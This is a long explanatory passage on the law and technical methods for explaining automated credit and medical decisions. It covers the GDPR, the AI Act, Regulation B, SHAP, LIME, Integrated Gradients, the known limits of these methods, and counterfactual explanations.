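The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The CJEU paused CK's case until it had decided *SCHUFA*, a dispute about a German credit bureau, in December 2023. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held in *SCHUFA* that automated credit scoring is itself an automated decision if another business "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. That ruling made it harder for Dun & Bradstreet to argue that it had not decided anything because it had only supplied an assessment and the phone operator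 had refused the contract.

Without that ruling, people could have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The bureau would have referred them to the lender, and the lender might not have known how the bureau calculated the score. But under the ruling, not every use of a score counts as a solely automated decision. A bank whose loan officers weigh each application and often depart from the score could still argue that a person decides.

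Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. Consumers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Member states must apply it from 20 November 2026.

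Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes credit scoring but not systems that detect financial fraud. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

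#### When the AI Act's duties begin

The EU postponed many of the AI Act's duties in July 2026, but not Article 86. *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain Article 13 and most other duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes no exception for that chapter, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies.

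Article 86 may have little effect for now because of a transitional rule in Article 111(2). If a high-risk system is in service before the main duties begin, the Act applies to the organisations that supply or use it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The original cut-off was 2 August 2026, but the amendment tied it to the postponed start of the third chapter, which for credit scoring most naturally means 2 December 2027. All credit models in use today predate that cut-off. Read literally, the rule means that a private bank owes no explanation under Article 86 today, and will never owe one for its present model unless it changes the model's design significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

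A court might reject this reading, since it deprives Article 86 of most of its effect during a period when the legislature chose to leave it in force. Until a court rules, a reviewer would do better to rely on the GDPR and, from November, also on the national laws implementing the Consumer Credit Directive.

### Explanations for the people who use a system

Article 13 of the AI Act concerns a different use of explanations. It requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and act on it appropriately. Developers must supply instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, capabilities and limitations, how to interpret its output, and the measures for human oversight. In the loan example, a loan officer would use these instructions to judge when not to trust a score.

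The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use that the developer specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This is narrower than the intended use that an explainability review examines, because the developer's instructions may omit details such as a loan officer having only two minutes per file. If a bank changes the purpose of a general-purpose language model by setting it to score loan applicants, the bank takes on the developer's legal duties under the Act, including those in Article 13.

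The AI Act gives less help to the doctor asking about ibuprofen. Annex III includes systems that decide eligibility for public healthcare or triage emergency patients, but not those that give clinical advice, so Article 86 does not apply. Article 13 could apply from August 2028 if the software counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Even then, the European Commission can limit the requirement where medical device law already offers equivalent protection.

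US law asks a question much closer to the doctor's own. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device and so escapes device regulation. To qualify, it must meet four conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
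- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The last condition is a test of explanation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces it, replaced its 2022 guidance with a revised version in January 2026, but the conditions are set by statute. Developers whose software can be checked face lighter regulation, but the test does not oblige anyone to provide an explanation. A developer who prefers an opaque product can seek approval for it as a device.

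Under this test, a link to the passage about warfarin and anti-inflammatory drugs would help the doctor a great deal, because she can read it and form her own opinion. A confidence score of 90% would help very little, and a heat map over the words of her question wouldn't give her any medical grounds for the advice. The exemption covers only software intended for health professionals, so software intended for patients does not qualify, however good its sources are.

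The test is less clear than the GDPR about whether an explanation must be faithful. "The basis" of a recommendation could mean either what led the software to make it or the medical evidence that supports it. If the aim is to preserve the doctor's own judgement, sound evidence may be enough, even if the model produced its answer before it found the supporting guideline.

### Credit refusals in the United States

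American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before the current wave of AI. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score or meet its internal standards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but this duty does not depend on them because it is in the regulation itself.

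Under the bureau's official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, which is again a requirement of faithfulness. The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. For a points-based score, it accepts as the main reasons the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either the average of people who only just passed or the average of all applicants.

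The two methods can produce different letters. Suppose an applicant's points are as follows:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 30 | 32 |

Compared with people who just passed, she is 5 points short on balances and 20 short on credit history, so credit history comes first. Compared with all applicants, she is 25 points short on balances and 22 short on credit history, so balances come first. Both letters would be accurate, but which one she received might change what she worked on first to improve her chances.

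The American duty also requires less detail than the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment. The commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. The lender does not have to say how much would need to change either, so in the US it could give "card balances" as a reason without telling the applicant how much to pay off. A European lender that gave only those two words would struggle to show that it had explained the procedure it applied to the applicant's data.

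### How existing explanation methods compare with the law

None of these laws names a technical method, so lenders and developers have to work out which methods are sufficient. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) scores ten methods against the AI Act, chosen because they appeared in at least 10 of 30 recent surveys. A legal expert on the team decided which properties each article demands, and the team marked every method from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT supplied initial marks, and the researchers changed all of them after reviewing the literature.

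For Article 86, they judged that an explanation should be faithful, robust and short. Faithfulness means that it includes the features that affected the output and no others. Robustness combines consistency between similar inputs with resistance to manipulation, which counts for half as much. The overall score is the average of the three:

S = (faithfulness + robustness + brevity) / 3

The table shows five of the ten methods, with scores calculated from the published marks and formula.

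| Method | What it produces | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A feature attribution | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | A short if-then rule | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | A set of rules | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | Counterfactual notes | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | A feature attribution | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

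SHAP ranks first, but its full marks for faithfulness assume exact calculation, and Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that the approximate versions can be less faithful. If both of its faithfulness marks fell from 5 to 3, its overall score would drop to 0.67, just below that of Anchors. The ranking held when the researchers changed the weights given to the legal requirements by up to 0.2. They did not vary the marks for the methods in the same way, although those are the more subjective part of the calculation. They say that the scores indicate promising methods and do not prove compliance.

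DiCE scores poorly on robustness because it can suggest different changes each time it runs, so two applicants with identical files might receive different advice. Yet its output is the closest of the five to the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested for CK. The scoring doesn't directly contradict the court, which was interpreting the GDPR, but no part of the formula measures whether a person could use the explanation to contest a decision.

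State and colleagues showed legal academics and practitioners several explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP values and examples of similar cases with a different outcome. Nine people completed the questionnaire, and the researchers conducted six interviews. The researchers report that the explanations were hard to understand and lacked information. The experts had mixed views on whether the explanations complied with the GDPR, and no single method emerged as compliant.

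The sample is too small to show what lawyers in general think, and the study considered only the GDPR. Its most useful finding is that whether the experts thought an explanation complied was closely connected to how well it let people exercise their rights. This agrees with the CJEU's reasoning and suggests a test. Before choosing a method, a bank could give the refusal letter to people who have never seen the model and ask them to write the objection they would send back.

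## Feature attributions and their limits

SHAP and LIME, two of the methods Sovrano and colleagues compared, produce feature attributions. So does Integrated Gradients, which is for neural networks and other models whose outputs vary smoothly. The three methods define a feature's share of the output differently, so they can give different numbers for the same prediction.

### How the three methods work

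LIME, which dates from 2016, replaces the model with a simple formula that holds only near one input. To explain a loan refusal, the software:

1. makes many slightly altered copies of the application
2. runs the model on each copy
3. finds the weighted sum of the features that best matches the model's outputs
4. reports the weights as the attribution.

In symbols, it chooses the weights w₀, w₁, …, wₙ that minimise

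average of [f(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ)]² + λ(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

where f is the model, z is an altered copy with n features, and λ is a penalty that keeps the weights small. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, use this version and draw the copies from a bell curve centred on the input. The width of the curve is a choice, and a wider one can change the weights because it brings in less similar applications.

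SHAP, from 2017, uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of a cooperative game. The features are the players. For any set S of features, the software keeps the applicant's own values for S, fills in the rest from the baseline data, and averages the model's outputs. Call this average v(S). Feature j contributes the amount by which v changes when j joins the set. Since that amount depends on which features are already there, SHAP averages it over every order in which the features could join:

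Φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The attributions always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score for the baseline data. A model with 30 features has more than a billion sets of features, so the software usually estimates the sum from a sample of them.

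The standard software fills in missing features by drawing them from the baseline data without checking that they fit the values it has kept, so it may run the model on a 19-year-old with a 30-year credit history. The alternative is to draw only values that fit, but this can attribute part of the output to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a model's output equals feature 1, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and feature 2 always has the same value as feature 1. For the input (1,1), the standard method gives 0.5 to feature 1 and nothing to feature 2, while the alternative gives each of them 0.25.

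Integrated Gradients, also from 2017, usually compares the input with a single baseline input, such as a black image. The software moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the actual input x. Along the way it measures how steeply the output responds to each feature, then multiplies the average steepness by the feature's total change:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. These attributions also add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. The method doesn't suit decision trees, whose output is constant except where it jumps.

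All three methods can also score the words in the doctor's question about ibuprofen, but whether a retrieved passage shaped the answer falls under provenance.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose a bank's fraud model outputs 1, flagging a payment, only if the payment is online and goes to a new payee. A customer makes a payment that meets both conditions, so the input is (1,1). The SHAP values depend on what the bank compares this payment with. It could use an all-zero baseline, meaning a payment at a branch to an existing payee, or its past payments, of which 90% were online and 10% went to a new payee. Assume the two features are independent.

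| Features kept from the payment | v(S), all-zero baseline | v(S), past payments |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.09 |
| Online | 0 | 0.10 |
| New payee | 0 | 0.90 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two features there are only two orders, so each attribution is the average of two differences:

- all-zero baseline, either feature: ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5
- past payments, online: ½(0.10 − 0.09) + ½(1 − 0.90) = 0.055
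- past payments, new payee: ½(0.90 − 0.09) + ½(1 − 0.10) = 0.855

The model and the payment are the same in both calculations, and both features are necessary for the flag. The model would not have flagged the payment if the customer had gone to a branch, although someone who reads 0.055 may conclude that paying online hardly mattered. Measured against past payments, "new payee" gets most of the credit because it is the unusual feature, much as people blame a fire on the spark and take the oxygen for granted. This is reasonable for an investigator who wants to know what sets the payment apart from others, but it would mislead a customer who wants to know how to avoid another flag.

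Integrated Gradients gives the same numbers as SHAP here if the model multiplies the two features together and both methods average over the same baseline data. LIME has no baseline, but its weights similarly depend on the altered copies it uses. If the copies cover the four possible payments equally and there is no penalty, each feature gets a weight of 0.5. If the copies are tiny changes around (1,1), each feature gets a weight of 1, and the weights add up to twice the model's output.

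### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues studied whether a user can learn from an attribution how the model behaves near one input. They considered two tasks. In recourse, the user wants to know whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, as when an applicant asks whether paying off some debt would help. In spurious-feature detection, the user wants to know whether the output responds at all to a feature such as a watermark on an X-ray.

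Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients but not LIME. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline average. It is linear if, when a model only adds up separate effects, each feature receives the attribution it would get on its own.

A model with a single feature shows the problem with completeness. Suppose a credit model looks only at card balances, the average score is 0.10, and the applicant's is 0.23. Completeness then requires her balances to receive 0.13, however the model scores slightly higher or lower balances. Paying off £100 might lower her score in one such model but raise it in another, where the score falls as balances rise near hers. The attribution is 0.13 in both, so she cannot tell from it which model scored her.

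The theorem generalises this example. Imagine a user who starts from one hypothesis, say "raising this feature raises the output", and uses the attribution to keep or reject it. Specificity is the chance that she keeps the hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that she rejects it when it is false. If she ignored the attribution and rejected the hypothesis on a coin toss, the two would be 0.5 each. With a biased coin they could be 0.8 and 0.2, but they would still add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee a higher total:

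specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

"No better than random guessing" refers to the worst case among the models the user might face. She may be wrong less than half the time with a particular model, but she cannot be sure of that from the attribution alone.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that each feature can vary within a range around the input, and some of the baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the possible models are flexible enough to behave one way near the input and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are this flexible, but linear models aren't, and their attributions do reveal the direction of the effect.

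A worst-case result could still be irrelevant in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. For a family of simple curves with one feature, the attribution had the wrong sign in at least a quarter of cases. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and found the true answers by varying each feature directly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, no method was clearly better than guessing.

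People use SHAP to predict the effect of changing a feature, though a defender could fairly reply that it was never meant for this. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival measure.

#### Asking the model directly

An organisation that runs a model can answer such questions by changing the input and running the model again. In the fraud example, two extra runs are enough. Changing "online" to "branch" removes the fraud flag, and so does changing the payee, which shows that both features are necessary for the flag.

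When a feature can take many values, the user has to try several. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for detecting whether an output responds to a feature. Suppose the output changes by at most L for each unit of the feature, and the user tries k random values within a distance δ. The test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a change of size ε with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ᵏ

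With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs of the model give a 92% chance of detection. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features require about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. Direct queries do better than attributions because they measure the behaviour in question, whereas a complete attribution mixes it with the model's behaviour on distant inputs. But the applicant usually can't run the bank's model, so the bank has to make the queries for her.

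### When an attribution is informative

Whether an attribution tells its reader anything at all about the model is a broader question. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, start with what the reader already knows: the prediction, and the general class of models that the developer might have used. They then compare two groups:

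- the models in the class that give this prediction
- the models that give both this prediction and this explanation.

If the second group is smaller, the explanation has ruled something out. But it may have ruled out a few odd models and left the reader no wiser about the rest. An explanation therefore counts as informative only if the second group is also less complex. The measure of this is Rademacher complexity, which is the ability of a group of models to fit random noise. Take m random inputs, toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1, and find the model g whose outputs match the labels best. The complexity is the average, over many repetitions, of

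largest value over g of (1/m) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ)

where σᵢ is the label of input xᵢ. If the remaining models fit noise as well as before, the reader has learned nothing substantial about how the model treats other inputs.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the output's slope for each feature) | All differentiable functions | Functions whose slopes are limited and change slowly |
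| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees up to a fixed depth |
| SHAP | Sums of one-feature trees of any depth | – |

The proof for decision trees shows why SHAP values reveal no more than a slope at a single point, even though they use data from far away. The SHAP values at an input depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with it. A tree of unlimited depth can divide the rest of the space finely enough to fit almost any pattern there without changing those values.

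Every real tree has a limited depth, so these results don't mean that the SHAP values of a bank's model are uninformative. But the applicant doesn't know the limit. Telling her or her adviser that the trees are at most three levels deep would make the same SHAP values informative. Any reduction in complexity, however small, counts as informative, so an informative explanation may still be useless for her decision. Despite the paper's sweeping title, Günther and colleagues present the general claim as a conjecture and prove it for particular methods and classes of model.

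Günther and colleagues also find it hard to imagine that explanations of this kind, in their current form, could be appropriate under Article 86 of the AI Act. Sovrano and colleagues ranked SHAP first for the same article, but they scored general properties of the method, whereas Günther and colleagues asked what a reader can deduce from one result.

### A decisive feature with a score of zero

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe models in which SHAP gives zero to the only feature that matters. One of them has two features and four possible inputs, all equally likely:

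| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The input to explain is (1,1). As long as feature 1 stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever happens to feature 2. Yet the averages v(S) are 0.75 with no features kept, 1 with feature 1, 1.25 with feature 2, and 1 with both. The SHAP values are therefore:

- feature 1: ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0
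- feature 2: ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

Feature 1 raises the average when it joins first and lowers it by the same amount when it joins second, so its contributions cancel out. Létoffé and colleagues also construct a continuous model with the same fault, so limiting how fast a model's output can change does not prevent it.

They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction, which is the strict sense of a sufficient reason. They call a score misleading if it is zero for a relevant feature or nonzero for an irrelevant one. A defender of SHAP could object that this definition assumes what it is meant to prove, since SHAP divides a difference from the average among the features and isn't meant to show which features guarantee a prediction. The arithmetic is still correct, and a person who reads zero as "made no difference" will be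 wrong about feature 1.

Their remedy keeps Shapley's formula but sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 if they don't. In the example above, feature 1 now scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. In the fraud example, both features score 0.5 whatever the bank's past payments look like. However, the scores no longer show how much a feature moved the output. For complex models, the software can check the guarantee only against a sample of inputs.

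It is less clear how often the problem arises in practice. Létoffé and colleagues compared the five top-ranked features under the old and new scores on eleven datasets, using a measure that runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. They report essentially no correlation, but their averages range from 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises to 0 for a neural network that reads handwritten digits. Low agreement shows that the two definitions of importance differ, but it doesn't by itself show that SHAP's is wrong.

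### Earlier warnings

Doubts about attributions predate these theorems. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues published sanity checks for saliency maps, the heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced a classifier. One check scrambles the classifier's learned parameters, which should change any map that reflects what the classifier has learned. Some well-known kinds of map hardly changed. The check is still in use, and Lago and colleagues applied a version of it to their mammogram heat maps.

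By 2022 several studies had found that different explanation methods, or different settings of one method, could give widely different explanations of the same prediction. Some of this disagreement is unsurprising because the methods measure different things, as the fraud example shows. But it lets a developer pick whichever explanation looks best. Researchers later showed how to develop a model so that its explanations always look harmless.

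Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can also manipulate the explanations LIME and SHAP produce. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs, many of which would never occur in real life. A developer can build a model that discriminates against real applicants but not on the artificial inputs, and the attributions will then hide the discrimination. Günther and colleagues' 2025 paper includes a mathematical version of this weakness. If two features are always equal in the real data, changing the model's output for inputs where they differ alters the SHAP values without altering any real prediction.

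Later research gives more reason to doubt that a better algorithm will fix these problems. It has also identified the conditions under which attributions can be trusted.

### What makes attributions more dependable

One option is to use a simpler model. In an additive model, the output is a sum of separate effects, one for each feature:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

In an additive model, each SHAP value is the feature's effect minus its average effect in the baseline data, and it doesn't depend on the other features. The points-based credit score in the Regulation B example is additive, so the refused woman's SHAP values are exactly her shortfalls against the baseline group, with a minus sign. The choice of baseline therefore affects the order of her reasons even in this easiest case.

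Additivity alone does not make an attribution informative, as the last row of the table on informativeness shows. If the effect of card balances jumps up and down with every extra pound, the applicant can't infer anything about the effect at £3,900 from an exact figure for £4,000. A scorecard with a few wide bands avoids this problem.

For a more complicated model, the developer can supply a stability bound, which guarantees that each attribution stays within a stated distance of the reported one for all inputs in a stated region. Suppose the bank guarantees that, for similar applicants, each of the three attributions is within 0.02 of the applicant's. Since the attributions and the average add up to the score, similar applicants' scores must be within 0.06 of hers. Their scores therefore lie between 0.17 and 0.29, above the cut-off of 0.15, so she can infer that the bank's model would refuse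 all of them, which she could not do without the bound.

#### The explanation card for SHAP

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes explanation cards, which put such guarantees into words for the person who will use the explanation. The developer works out which conclusions are valid for a particular output and prints them beside it, so that users don't have to know the mathematics. One of the paper's cards is for loan applicants and accompanies a counterfactual note. Another is for a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's prediction of heart disease.

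The doctor's patient is 43 years old, and the SHAP value for his age is −0.22. A standard plot shows the SHAP values for age across many patients, and they rise with age to around zero at 53. The doctor might draw three conclusions:

- Patients of a similar age with similar test results have similar SHAP values for age.
- This patient's predicted risk would be higher if he were 53.
- The predicted risk rises with age.

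All three can be false. In a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, patients of nearly the same age had SHAP values for age with opposite signs. In another model, these values rose with age among a patient's neighbours, but when the researchers increased only that patient's age, his predicted risk fell. His age also affected the SHAP values of other features, possibly including chest pain during exercise, and the plot for age did not show those changes.

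To make the card, the software finds the 50 patients most similar to the one being assessed and uses the range of their values to define a region. In the example, the region covers men aged 29 to 62 with resting blood pressure between 112 and 160, along with limits on cholesterol, heart rate and other measurements. The card shows the 50 patients' SHAP values for age, with a line fitted through them. The software then varies the age of each patient within the region, records how the prediction changes, and draws dotted lines around the largest and smallest changes. If these lines are close together, the doctor can treat the plot as a rough guide to how age affects the prediction. If they are far apart, she should not connect the plot with the prediction at all.

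Both results came from the same model, with narrow dotted lines for one patient and wide ones for another. Approving the SHAP software once for the whole model would therefore be a mistake, because each output needs its own check.

The card has weaknesses. The dotted lines cover only the 50 patients that the software tried, so another patient in the region could fall outside them. The region also runs from age 29 to 62, which is a wide range for patients described as "similar". The mathematical guarantee linking stable SHAP values to an additive model has an error bound that grows with the square of the number of features, so it weakens quickly as features are added. Nobody has yet tested whether doctors understand the card, and Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work. Even so, the card offers more than a list of SHAP values alone, since it can show the doctor when the list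 is no use to her.

### Tests that a reviewer can run

The reviewer first needs to know the method, its settings and the baseline. The developer should settle these before seeing the results, so that they aren't tempted to choose a flattering explanation. The following tests need access to the model, and some also need access to the training process.

| Test | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
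| Sum | Add the attributions to the baseline average (SHAP or Integrated Gradients) | The total differs from the output |
| Known answer | Run the same software on a model simple enough to work out by hand | The software gets it wrong |
| Baseline | Repeat the calculation with another reasonable baseline | The main reasons change |
| Direct query | Change one feature by a realistic amount and run the model again | The output moves the other way, or not at all |
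| Similar cases | Calculate attributions for the nearest real cases | Their signs or order differ widely |
| Duplicate feature | Add a copy of a feature in other units and retrain | The order of the reasons changes |
| Retraining | Train the model again with a different random seed | The predictions stay the same but the reasons change |
| Scrambling | Replace the learned parameters with random ones | The attributions barely change |

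The direct query matters most for the applicant, who will act on the reasons she receives. A developer looking for bugs should probably start with scrambling and known answers. A failed retraining test needs careful interpretation, because two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. The attributions may be faithful to both models, in which case the reasons in the applicant's letter depend on the random seed used in training.

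Duplicate features can also change the main reason given in a refusal letter. Suppose the credit model adds up its features' effects, and card balances contribute 0.09 to a refusal while a short credit history contributes 0.06. If the bank records balances in both pounds and dollars and the retrained model uses the two equally, each balance feature contributes 0.045. Credit history then ranks as the main reason, although nothing about the applicant has changed. The reviewer should add the two balance figures before ranking the reasons.

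Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an index that covers several of these tests. They make small changes to the input, the features, the model or the data, and measure the average distance Δ between the old attributions and the new ones. The index is

1 / (1 + Δ)

so a value of 1 means that the attributions did not change. The index makes it easier to compare methods, but it depends on the scale of the attributions. Suppose a little noise in the application changes the attributions from 0.09, 0.06 and −0.02 to 0.05, 0.10 and −0.02. Adding up the absolute differences gives a distance of 0.08 and an index of 0.93. That looks excellent, yet the main reason for the refusal has switched from card balances to credit history. A reviewer of refusal letters should therefore also count how often the order changes. An explanation that never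 changes scores a perfect 1 even if it has nothing to do with the model, and Sengupta and colleagues say that the index is meant to complement tests of faithfulness.

### Conclusions that no attribution supports

Even an attribution that passes every test describes only the model, not cause and effect in the world. Chest pain during exercise may raise a patient's predicted risk of heart disease, but relieving the pain would not necessarily protect his heart. Günther and colleagues warn against this causal reading of SHAP in their paper on explanation cards. A doctor who wants to know the effect of a treatment needs evidence from trials or other causal studies.

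An attribution also does not show that the output is correct. If a credit file contains somebody else's debt, the score will be wrong, but the SHAP values will still add up to it exactly.

Fairness needs separate evidence too. If a bank leaves sex out of its credit model, sex receives no attribution, but part-time work or gaps in employment may act as proxies for it. Even if the model includes sex, its SHAP value may be zero because its effects cancel out or because a dishonest developer arranged that result. To find out whether the bank treats men and women alike, the reviewer has to compare its refusals and mistakes for the two groups.

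## Counterfactual notes

In a counterfactual note, the bank tells a refused applicant what would have got her the loan. She may care more about this than about how a feature attribution divides up her score. The CJEU left room for explanations of this kind in CK's case. The bank can confirm that a note is true of its model by running the model once with the changed values. It is harder to find out whether the applicant would get the loan if she acted on the note.

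### How software finds a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the formulation on which much later work builds. Let f be the model, x the applicant's data and y′ the output she wants. The software looks for altered data x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is large when the output is far from y′. The term d is the distance between the altered data and the real data. The software repeats the search with increasing values of λ until the output is close enough to y′.

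A pound of income and a year of credit history have no common unit, so the distance needs a scale. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance between a person's value and the median:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

A £5,000 rise in income counts as a small change if incomes vary widely and a large one if nearly everyone earns the same. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the note short.

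The choice of distance strongly affects the counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then looked for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average prediction. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, a plain squared distance produced a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. The MAD-weighted distance kept the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

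The search also produced fractional and negative values for race, which the data records only as 0 or 1. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result. The notes for the black students then included a change of race to white, which showed that the model's predictions depended on race. The notes for the white students did not mention race, even though the same model scored them. So a note that omits a protected characteristic is not evidence that the model ignores it.

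Later methods add constraints to the search. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from feasibility. A counterfactual is plausible if it describes a person who could exist, which rules out the grade average of 8.4. It is feasible if the applicant could make the change, which rules out becoming younger. Without a plausibility constraint, the search can end in inputs that never occur in practice. Image classifiers are an extreme case, because changes too small for a person to see can flip the label.

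### Who chooses among several valid notes

Most refusals have many valid counterfactuals. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a bank grants a loan if

salary + 5 × account balance

exceeds $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. She could reach the threshold with a salary of $100,000, a balance of $30,000, or a salary of $87,500 and a balance of $27,500.

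The distance measure determines which of these changes the software reports. Suppose the MAD for salaries is $20,000, so the $25,000 salary change has a distance of 25,000 / 20,000 = 1.25. If the MAD for balances is $10,000, the $5,000 balance change has a distance of 0.5, and the applicant gets advice to save more. If the MAD for balances is $2,500, the distance is 2, and she gets advice to earn more. The advice depends on the spread of other customers' balances, even though her circumstances and the lending rule are the same in both cases.

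The bank therefore chooses which counterfactuals an applicant receives when it sets the distance and the constraints, often without noticing. It could also choose them deliberately. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) discusses "explanation hacking", Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's term for picking the counterfactuals that serve the decision-maker's interests. For example, a bank might advise an applicant to open a savings account and not mention that it would have approved her if she were married. Both counterfactuals could be true, so checking the note she received would not expose the omission.

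Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. The applicant may know things the bank usually doesn't, such as that she is about to be promoted or that she can't save while she looks after a parent. A reviewer should ask for the full list of candidate counterfactuals and the rule used to select among them, and check whether the applicant can ask for an alternative.

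### Changing the data and changing one's life

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual as a change to some variables while all the others stay constant. Software can change salary alone, but people usually can't change their salary without changing other variables too. A valid counterfactual note is therefore not enough to give someone recourse, the ability to get a better decision by acting differently.

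Karimi and colleagues continue their example by supposing that people save 30% of their salary. If the applicant's salary rises by $10,000 to $85,000, her balance rises by $3,000 to $28,000, and her total is

85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000

She has reached the threshold with a raise of about 13%, whereas the note specified 33%. In other cases, following a note achieves nothing. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers using a model that predicts a higher yield for a rice paddy at a higher altitude. Higher ground is also colder, which could cancel out the benefit.

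"Algorithmic Recourse: From Counterfactual Explanations to Interventions" proves that changing only the features named in a counterfactual note reliably produces the data the note describes if and only if those features affect none of the others. The paper proposes searching instead for the easiest set of actions, using a causal model to calculate how each action changes other features. This gives better advice if the causal model is right. However, it requires complete equations for how the features affect one another and assumes no hidden common causes, and few banks could meet those conditions for their customers' finances.

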